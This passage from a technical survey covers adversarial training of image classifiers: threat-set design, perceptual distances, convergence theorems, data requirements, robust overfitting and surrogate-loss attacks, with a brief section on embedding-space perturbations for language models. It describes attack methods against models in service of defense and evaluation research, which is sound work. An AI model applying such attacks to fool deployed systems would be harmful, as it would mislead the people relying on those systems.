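Sharif and colleagues tested the second requirement with 399 participants, who chose a label for each image from ten options. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
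|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two perturbations of the same norm can look entirely different to a person. The experiment by Sharif and colleagues is weaker evidence against the budgets now in use, because it used an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1, as Goodfellow and colleagues had. That is about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people.

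Other distances did not do much better. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on when people first notice a difference between two images. No pixel norm matched their judgments, nor did a standard index of structural similarity or distances computed from a neural network's internal values. The pixel 3-norm came closest.

### Balls that cross the true class boundary

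In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the second requirement fails. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true label. Adversarial training with a budget above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ trains the model to predict $y$ even for some perturbed inputs whose true label is no longer $y$.

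A budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ can still be too small. Suppose an input has two coordinates and its true label depends only on the sign of the first. At $x=(0.2,0)$, a change of just over 0.2 in the first coordinate flips the label but no change in the second does, so no single $\ell_\infty$ budget suits both coordinates. A budget of 0.1 leaves the model free to change its answer when the second coordinate moves by 1. A budget of 0.5 requires the model to keep its answer when the second coordinate moves by up to 0.5, but it also requires the model to mislabel $(-0.3,0)$.

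Tramèr et al. (2020) showed on MNIST that edits within the perturbation budget can change which digit people see. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a similar-looking training digit with a different label and moved the test digit toward it as far as the budget allowed. They also edited digits by hand. An edit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

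| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When edits within a budget of 0.3 changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and the PGD-trained network never did. A certified network was proven to be 87% accurate for every perturbation up to 0.4, measured against the original labels. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited images, so the proof, though correct, certified answers that people considered wrong.

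Such a network can still do well on the test set because MNIST contains only neat, centered digits, and few or no real examples lie in the region where the network is wrong. Some crude features are also reliable within the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps predict an 8 in MNIST, though it would hardly do so among handwritten digits in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

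A better distance might avoid the problem by placing every image with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With that distance and one labeled example of each class, a program could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

The experiments cover only MNIST, the one image dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations. In photographs, perturbations not much larger than those in use can change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet category.

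In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compared the most robust classifier with the most accurate one for small budgets, two labels and classifiers of any shape. The robust boundary lies within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the most accurate classifier's boundary if the latter is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. With a constant of 1, a budget of 0.01 would move the boundary by at most 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The result holds for any norm, provided that one label becomes clearly more likely as soon as one leaves the boundary. It describes an ideal classifier, and a real network may lose more accuracy.

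### A threat set that makes training counterproductive

A threat set can meet both requirements and still be a bad one to train on. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) studied what they called directed attacks, perturbations that remove information about the class without changing the class itself, such as poor lighting or a small black square over part of the object.

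Their theorem concerns a linear classifier. The first coordinate of each input is $+r/2$ or $-r/2$, depending on the label, and the others are random noise. The adversary may move only the first coordinate, by at most $\varepsilon < r/2$, so the true label never changes. With fewer training examples than noise coordinates, a classifier can separate the training set using noise alone. Training converges to the weights that maximize the smallest margin in the training set. The weight on the first coordinate is then proportional to $r/2-\varepsilon$, and the combined weight on the noise is proportional to $\gamma$, the margin that noise alone can achieve. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weight on the first coordinate, and the classifier relies more on noise.

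For example, take $r/2=6$, $\gamma=6$, a budget of 4.5 and noise with standard deviation 1:

| Training | Weight on the signal | Weight on the noise | Error, no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 6 | about 0% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 6 | 6.7% | 35.4% |

Adversarial training raised error even under the attack used in training. Clarysse and colleagues proved that in this setting robust error always rises with the training budget. The result also holds for small $\ell_1$ balls, whose worst perturbation falls on a single coordinate.

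The same pattern appeared with neural networks. On photographs of water birds and land birds, with an adversary that controlled the lighting on the bird, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few examples, and a lower one when there were many. It also gave a higher robust error on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attack was a black square of $2\times2$ pixels. A developer with little data should therefore compare adversarial training with ordinary training before assuming that the matching threat set helps.

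### Several balls at once

The min-max formula works with any perturbation set $S$, so researchers have responded to these criticisms by changing $S$. The simplest change is to combine several norm balls. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter let the adversary choose any perturbation from an $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_1$ ball, each with its own budget.

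For a linear score, the inner problem stays easy because the margin falls by the largest of the three products $\varepsilon_p\lVert w\rVert_*$, each using its own ball's budget and dual norm. For a network, the developer can run one attack per ball and either train on the worst result or average all three losses. Averaging is a different objective from the worst case, because a model can have a low average loss and still be weak in one ball, and the attacker can choose that ball.

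Maini and colleagues proposed a third method, multi steepest descent. At each iteration, the attack computes the best step for each norm from the current point, projects each result back into its own ball and keeps the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore move from one ball to another and build on its earlier progress, which three separate attacks can't do. For the accuracies in the table, an image counts as correct only if every attack in all three balls fails.

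| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ ball only | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| Average of three attacks | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Worst of three attacks | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 47.0% |

Training on the worst of the three attacks would be the right method if every attack found its exact maximum. Its poor results on MNIST came largely from masked gradients, since most of these networks stayed above 50% accuracy under gradient attacks but a gradient-free attack lowered their accuracy. Wider protection also reduced accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, which on MNIST was 62.7% with multi steepest descent and 90.3% with $\ell_\infty$ training.

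### A budget for each example

Because $\varepsilon^*(x)$ differs between inputs, a single budget is too large for some images and too small for others. Sharif and colleagues suggested a separate threshold for each image. The inner problem hardly changes, since PGD runs as before but with radius $\varepsilon_i$ for example $i$, and for a linear model the margin of that example falls by $\varepsilon_i\lVert w\rVert_*$.

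Choosing $\varepsilon_i$ is difficult. Without an automatic method, people would have to judge every image, as Sharif and colleagues noted. The distance to the nearest training image with another label can be far too large to use as $\varepsilon_i$. The 7 and the 9 in Goodfellow's search differ by almost 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while people gave some digits a different label after edits of size 0.3.

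### Rotations and perceptual distance

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. A developer can include these in the threat set. The set then depends on the image, because the same rotation changes the pixels of different images differently. But it has only three dimensions, an angle and two shifts, so a program can search it without gradients. Trying every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts takes 775 forward passes per image, which is a lot for training but practical for testing.

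Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover all imperceptible changes with one set. They used LPIPS, a distance that passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal values. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of these values after rescaling, the set contains every $\tilde x$ with

$$\lVert\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

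In a study with about 14,000 judgments, the average LPIPS distance of each kind of attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack.

The inner problem becomes harder in two ways. First, the best small step is no longer the gradient or its sign. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $\phi$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the step points along $(J^\top J)^{-1}g$. For example, suppose $\phi$ responds ten times as strongly to the second of two pixels, and $g=(1,1)$. The step then points along $(1,0.01)$, so the attack almost entirely changes the pixel that the distance barely registers. For real images, computing the step takes an iterative solver. Second, the set isn't convex, so there is no simple projection. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that is zero inside the set and grows with the distance outside it:

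$$\max_{\tilde x}\ L(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \lVert\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\rVert_2-\varepsilon\big).$$

For training, they used a fast version of the attack that may end slightly outside the set. On CIFAR-10, they tested networks against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, spatial and recoloring attacks together.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
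| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual set | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

The perceptually trained network did best against the four attacks together without having trained on any of them, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 15 points lower than with $\ell_\infty$ training. Under the strongest perceptual attack, its accuracy fell to 9.8%. The quality of the threat set also depends on the network used to define it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes to an image can often reverse a perceptual metric's judgment of which of two images is more similar to a third.

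### Embeddings as a stand-in for text

For a language model, the natural threat set is a set of other texts, and a gradient step can't turn one word into another. Searching the set directly takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an attacker who appends 20 tokens to a prompt has about $10^{94}$ choices.

A language model first replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding. A developer can let the adversary perturb these vectors, usually within a norm ball, instead of changing the words. This makes the inner problem continuous again, so PGD works as it does on images.

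The new set, a ball around each token's embedding, contains vectors that correspond to no text, and it may omit the texts that matter. Suppose the nearest other token lies at distance 1 from each embedding and the budget is 0.1. The ball then contains no word swaps, and the highest loss found in it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss an attacker who types text can cause. Low loss in the ball is evidence about real attacks only if robustness to small shifts carries over to whole words. If the ball were large enough to contain every token's embedding, the exact maximum would be an upper bound for word swaps. But the ball would also contain swaps that change the prompt's meaning, so it would fail the second requirement.

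## Convergence and generalization, 2018 to 2026

Once the developer has fixed a threat set, adversarial training can still fail in two ways. It may never reach a low worst-case loss on the training images, or it may reach one that doesn't carry over to new images. Writing $\hat\rho(\theta)$ for the average worst-case loss on the training set, the robust risk is

$$\rho(\theta)=\hat\rho(\theta)+\big(\rho(\theta)-\hat\rho(\theta)\big).$$

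Training lowers $\hat\rho$, so a low $\hat\rho$ means that optimization succeeded. A low robust risk also requires a small gap between the robust loss on training images and on new ones. This gap is statistical and depends on the amount of data and the kind of model.

Mądry and colleagues reported that training loss fell, but this is evidence only about $\hat\rho$, the adversarial risk on the training set. Their wide CIFAR-10 network fitted the attacked training images and still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

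### Convergence with a nearly exact attack

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how well an attack has solved the inner problem. For a perturbation $\delta$ in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, with $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x+\delta$, it is

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\lVert\delta'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)^\top g=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\delta^\top g.$$

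The measure is the most the loss could still rise within the ball if the loss were linear with slope $g$. With a budget of 0.1, $g=(2,-1)$ and $\delta=(0.1,0.05)$, it is $0.3-0.15=0.15$. The first coordinate already maximizes the linear loss, and moving the second from 0.05 to $-0.1$ would add 0.15.

Their convergence theorem makes three assumptions:

- The gradients of the loss change smoothly with the parameters and the input.
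- For every training image, the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation across the whole ball, with curvature at least $\mu$.
- The random choice of batches adds noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$ to the training gradient.

If every attack ends with $c(\delta)\le\kappa$, then with a suitable learning rate the average squared gradient over $T$ training steps satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla\hat\rho(\theta_t)\rVert_2^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{MD}{T}}+\frac{2K^2\kappa}{\mu}.$$

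Here $D$ is the distance between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, $M$ is a smoothness constant, and $K$ limits how fast the parameter gradient changes as the input moves. If all these constants are 1, 10,000 steps and $\kappa=0.01$ give a bound of $0.04+0.02$. Longer training reduces the first term, but reducing the second requires a more exact attack. The theorem guarantees a point where the gradient is small, which need not be a minimum.

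Strong concavity is the assumption that real networks violate most clearly. If it held, every attack on an image would converge to the same point, but the 2017 restart study found attacks ending at many different points. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues, but the concavity in that work came from a penalty on distance, which a norm ball lacks. ReLU units also violate the first assumption, because their slope jumps.

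If the loss is not concave in the perturbation, $c(\delta)$ can be zero at a perturbation whose loss is far below the maximum. In the earlier one-coordinate example, where the network had weakened its own training attack, $c(\delta)$ is zero at the top of the small bump. The loss there is 0.12, while the highest loss in the range is 3.

The measure was still useful in practice. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell steadily as $c(\delta)$ approached zero. Wang and colleagues also found that exact attacks don't help early in training, since using FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data made the final network more robust. They then trained the wide network of 2017 with a limit on $c(\delta)$ that tightened over time. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.8% to 48.7%, but under an attack based on the gap between logits it rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%.

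### Convergence in very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, dropped the concavity assumption and allowed any attack. They assumed instead that the network is extremely wide and that its weights stay close to their random starting values. Near those values a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the outer problem is almost convex. They modeled the attack as an arbitrary change in the loss function at each step, a setting in which gradient descent is known to do well when the losses are convex.

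For a ReLU network with $H$ layers of width $m$, the training program projects each layer's weights back to within $R/\sqrt m$ of their starting values after every step. If $m$ is at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$ and of order $d^2$ for $d$ inputs, then with high probability some step of training reaches

$$\text{loss under the training attack}\ \le\ \text{lowest worst-case loss within that distance}+\tau.$$

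The required width is far larger than practical networks use. With two layers, $R=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and the unstated constants set to 1, it would be about 650 billion units per layer. Weights in real networks also move far from their initial values, as they did in the first layer of the 2017 MNIST network.

The left side of the inequality is the loss under the attack used in training, so the theorem does not bound the loss under a stronger attack. The FGSM-trained networks that PGD fooled on every image do not contradict it.

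Gao and colleagues showed that a robust network exists within a certain distance of the starting weights, but that distance can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) later extended the convergence analysis to ReLU networks trained without the projection step.

Gao and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why robust training needs larger networks. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Some networks with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ can fit any $n$ training points. To fit any $n$ well-separated points in $d$ dimensions together with the balls around them, a class needs a VC dimension of order at least $nd$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $n\log n$ is about 540,000 and $nd$ is about 150 million, ignoring constants.

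### Larger budgets and rougher loss surfaces

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the budget changes the loss as a function of the parameters. One of their illustrations has a single input $x=1$, one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$, which is low when $\theta x$ is very negative. The attacker picks $x+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $x-\varepsilon$ when it is negative, so the slope jumps at $\theta=0$:

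| Budget | Slope just below $\theta=0$ | Slope just above | Best $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | as negative as possible |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | as negative as possible |
| 1.2 | $-0.1$ | 1.1 | 0 |

At a budget of 1.2, the attacker can flip the sign of the input, and the best model ignores the input. Liu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier with several labels has such a budget, beyond which the optimal weights are all zero.

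For smooth networks they showed that the gradient of the worst-case loss can differ between two nearby parameter vectors by up to

$$K'\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+2\varepsilon K,$$

where $K'$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. The term $2\varepsilon K$ remains however close the two vectors are, because the worst perturbation can switch abruptly. Under Wang and colleagues' concavity assumption it could not switch, which is why their theorem has no such term.

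On CIFAR-10, a larger perturbation budget led to smaller gradients and less parameter movement over the first 2,000 updates. Over the last 2,000, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training, and it was larger for larger budgets. With a fixed learning rate, a large final gradient keeps the parameters bouncing, but they may still be close to a minimum, because a function with a kink, like $|\theta|$, has a steep slope right next to its lowest point.

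Liu and colleagues therefore started the budget at zero and raised it gradually. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, the error under PGD fell from 55.0% to 53.5% with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, it fell from 8.6% to 6.7%, and training worked over a wider range of learning rates. Raising the budget gradually makes the first part of training easier, as Wang and colleagues' weak early attacks do.

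### The direction of training on separable data

Linear classifiers allow sharper results because the inner maximum has a formula. If some hyperplane separates the training data even under the worst allowed perturbations, no finite weights minimize the worst-case cross-entropy. Training pushes the loss toward zero by making the weights ever larger, and the classifier depends only on the direction in which they grow. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the direction that maximizes the $\ell_2$ margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

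Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that training against an $\ell_2$ ball smaller than this margin leads to the same direction, and can get there much faster. If the margin is $\gamma$, the attack reduces it to $\gamma-\varepsilon$, so the weights must grow larger to reach the same loss. For a single example with exponential loss, where training time $t$ is the number of small steps times the learning rate, the weights have length

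$$\frac{\ln\big(1+(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2t\big)}{\gamma-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $t=10^6$, the weights have length 13.8 without an attack and 92 with a budget of 0.9. The part of the weights that points away from the correct direction stays bounded, so the direction becomes more accurate as the weights grow. Leaving aside other factors, reducing the error in the direction to 0.05 takes on the order of $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) steps in ordinary training and $1/0.05^2=400$ with a budget tuned close to the margin. In practice, nobody knows the margin beforehand. If the budget exceeds it, the loss has a finite minimizer, the same one as in ordinary training with a penalty on the weights.

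An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes the direction itself. Training then approaches the unit vector $w$ that maximizes the smallest margin left after the attack:

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i\,w^\top x_i-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big).$$

Two examples with the same label, at $(0.5,0.25)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, show the difference at a budget of 0.25:

| Training | Direction of $w$ | Smallest margin, no attack | Smallest margin under attack |
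|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $(0.894,0.447)$ | 0.559 | 0.224 |
| Adversarial | $(1,0)$ | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first example to zero, so adversarial training stops using that coordinate, which reduces the ordinary margin.

### Large steps

Li and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ result required step sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt d$, by a factor of roughly $e^{-55}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. In November 2026, Feng and Paudice proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that gradient descent approaches the same direction with any constant step size. The error in the direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and the two examples in the table show that no faster rate holds in general.

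In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a large step size chosen for a run of $T$ steps can reduce it to order $1/T^2$. Feng and Paudice showed that neither holds in general for adversarial training. For any number of steps $T$ above a threshold, they built a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss increases infinitely many times.

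The dataset is a single example with one feature of size 2 and a great many tiny features of size $1/(4T^2)$. The tiny features help the ordinary margin, but under attack they can only hurt, because the budget is larger than the features and the attacker can reverse their signs. Their weights should therefore be zero, but every step pushes them past zero. With $T=100$ and a budget of 1, the first step of size $\eta$ adds $2.5\eta$ to the ordinary margin and lets the attacker subtract about $20{,}000\eta$.

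This is a worst case that requires a very large input, with 1.6 billion features for 100 steps. On any fixed separable dataset, the loss still falls roughly like $1/t$. But features smaller than the perturbation budget are common in images, so the oscillation itself is plausible in practice.

Feng and Paudice also trained four kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in parameter space. In ordinary training, sharpness usually climbs to about 2 divided by the step size and hovers there. In adversarial training, it climbed, then oscillated and drifted downward. Randomly perturbing the images did not have this effect. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite, sharper minima at larger perturbation budgets, but they trained with small random batches and a different loss, so the two results are hard to compare.

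### How much data robustness needs

By 2018, optimization was no longer the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that a wide network reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. They asked whether this gap came from the method or from the problem itself.

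Their main example has two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. An input with label $y$ is $y\theta^*$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The class mean $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1, and $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A simple learner averages $y_ix_i$ over the training examples and uses the result as the weights $w$.

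Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1, $\sigma=5$ and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.5. The attacker can lower the score of a test input, $y\,w^\top x$, by $0.5\lVert w\rVert_1$.

| Training examples | Average score | Reduction by the attack | Standard deviation of the score | Error, no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 2,600 | under 0.01% | about 100% |
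| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 950 | about 0% | about 0.5% |

One example is enough for ordinary accuracy because the noise in $w$ mostly cancels in a sum over 10,000 coordinates. It does not cancel in $\lVert w\rVert_1$, which adds up absolute values, so every badly estimated weight helps the attacker. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the attack stops working once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ is small. When $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, this requires $n$ of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

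Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every algorithm has a robust error close to one half, however much computing power it uses. The examples support only a rough estimate of $\theta^*$, and every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so an attacker can subtract it from the inputs of one class and add it to those of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has only those examples.

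The result depends on the data distribution. In a second distribution, every coordinate is $-1$ or $+1$. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one training example again suffices for robustness, although linear classifiers still need many more. MNIST is close to this case. A fixed rounding layer reduced the number of MNIST images that Schmidt and colleagues needed for robust accuracy but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photos of house numbers, ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

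These theorems show that a large gap between training and test robustness can occur even with a perfect optimizer, but they don't establish how many images CIFAR-10 would need.

### Exact trade-offs in linear regression

More data does not remove every cost of robustness. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out the exact risks for Gaussian inputs with an $\ell_2$ attack. Let $\theta_0$ be the true weights and $S$ the ordinary risk of an estimate $\theta$. After scaling by the number of features, the robust risk is

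$$S+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt S+\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

They proved that the estimates with the best possible trade-off are shrunken copies of the true weights, $s\,\theta_0$ with $s$ at most 1. If the noise and the true weights both have size 1 and the budget is 0.5, the formula gives:

| Share $s$ of the true weights | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
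| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.53 | 1.22 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Even someone who knows $\theta_0$ exactly must trade off standard risk against adversarial risk, because smaller weights reduce the effect of the attacker's perturbation but make predictions on unperturbed inputs less accurate.

Javanmard and colleagues reduced the behavior of adversarial training on finite data to an optimization over five numbers. This description becomes exact as the dataset and the model grow in proportion. As the number of examples per weight increases, adversarial training with a suitable budget approaches the best possible trade-off.

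With fewer examples than weights, a small or moderate training budget also lowers the ordinary risk, much like a penalty on the weights. With ten examples per weight, increasing the budget soon raises that risk. These results agree with the early MNIST experiments, where adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits. They agree with the accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 only if those networks had plenty of data for ordinary accuracy. The small-sample benefit also depends on the attack. The $\ell_2$ ball treats all directions alike, whereas Clarysse and colleagues used directed attacks and found that adversarial training on small samples was harmful.

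### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, developers often train for as long as they can, since accuracy on new data rarely gets worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer adversarial training can reduce accuracy on new images that have been attacked. They repeated the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images with ten-step PGD throughout training. They lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data and again after 150.

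Shortly after the first drop, the network classified 56.8% of the attacked test images correctly. From then on the loss on attacked training images kept falling while robust test accuracy declined, to 48.6% at the end. They call this robust overfitting, and it occurred on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
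| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

After the first drop in the learning rate, better optimization made generalization worse. The network fitted the attacked training images too closely, though the attack still worked on new images. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, in which the training attack itself stops working. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but with the same decline and a lower peak.

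Choosing when to stop by looking at the test images would inflate the measured accuracy, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. With this method, a smaller residual network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% it reached at its best point in training. Early stopping also erased most of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances ordinary and robust accuracy, had reported a robust error of 43.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested with the same network design and attack, had an error of 42.3%. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

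Other standard remedies for overfitting helped less. At the end of training, the smaller network reached 44.8% robust accuracy with the best penalty on squared weights, 51.2% with random patches of each image masked, and 50.9% with training on blends of pairs of images. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted. Some researchers claim that a different training objective removes the overfitting.

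Only additional data clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images, used an ordinary classifier to label them, and reached 59.8% robust accuracy with their best network. This is what one would expect if the data shortage that Schmidt and colleagues described also limits CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fluctuated so much between epochs that it averaged only 52.9% at the end of training, so they still had to choose when to stop.

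## The surrogate-loss objection, 2019 to 2026

One proposed cause of robust overfitting is the loss used in the inner maximization. The attacker and the defender both target classification errors, but the usual objective replaces the zero-one loss with cross-entropy for both. Robey, Latorre, Pappas, Hassani and Cevher (2023) argued that cross-entropy is a suitable loss for the defender to minimize but a misleading one for the attacker to maximize, and that the two should optimize different functions.

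### Raising an upper bound

Cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so a defender who brings the cross-entropy close to zero also brings the error rate close to zero. The attacker wants to raise the zero-one loss from 0 to 1, but raising an upper bound on it may leave it at 0.

Suppose there are ten labels, the first is correct, and two allowed perturbations of an image lead the model to these probabilities:

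| Perturbation | Label 1 (correct) | Label 2 | Labels 3 to 10 | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 each | 2.21 | right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses A and fails, although B would have fooled the model.

A correct answer can have a higher cross-entropy than a wrong one only when there are more than two labels. With $K$ labels, if the wrong ones share their probability equally, the correct label can win with just over $1/K$, which gives a cross-entropy of almost $\ln K$. That is 2.30 for 10 labels and 6.9 for 1,000, while a wrong answer can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.69. With two labels, $\ln K$ is also 0.69, so the two ranges don't overlap. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, use the general two-label rule that a loss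 that never rises with the margin is largest at the perturbation with the smallest margin. With two labels, the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy is therefore misclassified if any allowed perturbation is.

With three labels, even exactly maximizing the surrogate loss can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Cevher and colleagues give a linear classifier whose logits at $(x_1,x_2)$ are $(-x_2,-x_1,x_1)$. At the input $(0,-1)$ the logits are $(1,0,0)$, and label 1 is correct. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8.

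| What the attacker maximizes | Best perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $(0,0.8)$ | $(0.2,0,0)$ | 0.97 | right |
| Lead of label 3 over label 1 | $(0.57,0.57)$ | $(0.43,-0.57,0.57)$ | 0.92 | wrong |

Cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong labels, so an attacker can increase it by raising several of them toward the correct label's score at once. An error requires only one wrong label to score higher than the correct one.

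Cevher and colleagues conclude that training on cross-entropy attacks guarantees no improvement in robustness. That conclusion is too strong for exact attacks, because the robust risk divided by 0.69 is still an upper bound on the share of inputs that an attack can cause the model to misclassify. The bound can be very loose, as perturbation A shows, and it fails when the attack doesn't reach the maximum loss. The objection is strongest for testing, because an evaluator who counts errors only at the cross-entropy maximizer will overestimate robustness.

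### A separate attack on each wrong label

The proposed remedy gives the attacker a function that is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Let $f_j$ be the logit of label $j$ and $y$ the correct label. The lead of a wrong label $j$ is

$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta).$$

The attacker looks for the wrong label and the allowed perturbation with the largest lead:

$$(j^*,\delta^*)\in\arg\max_{j\ne y,\ \delta\in S}M_j(\delta).$$

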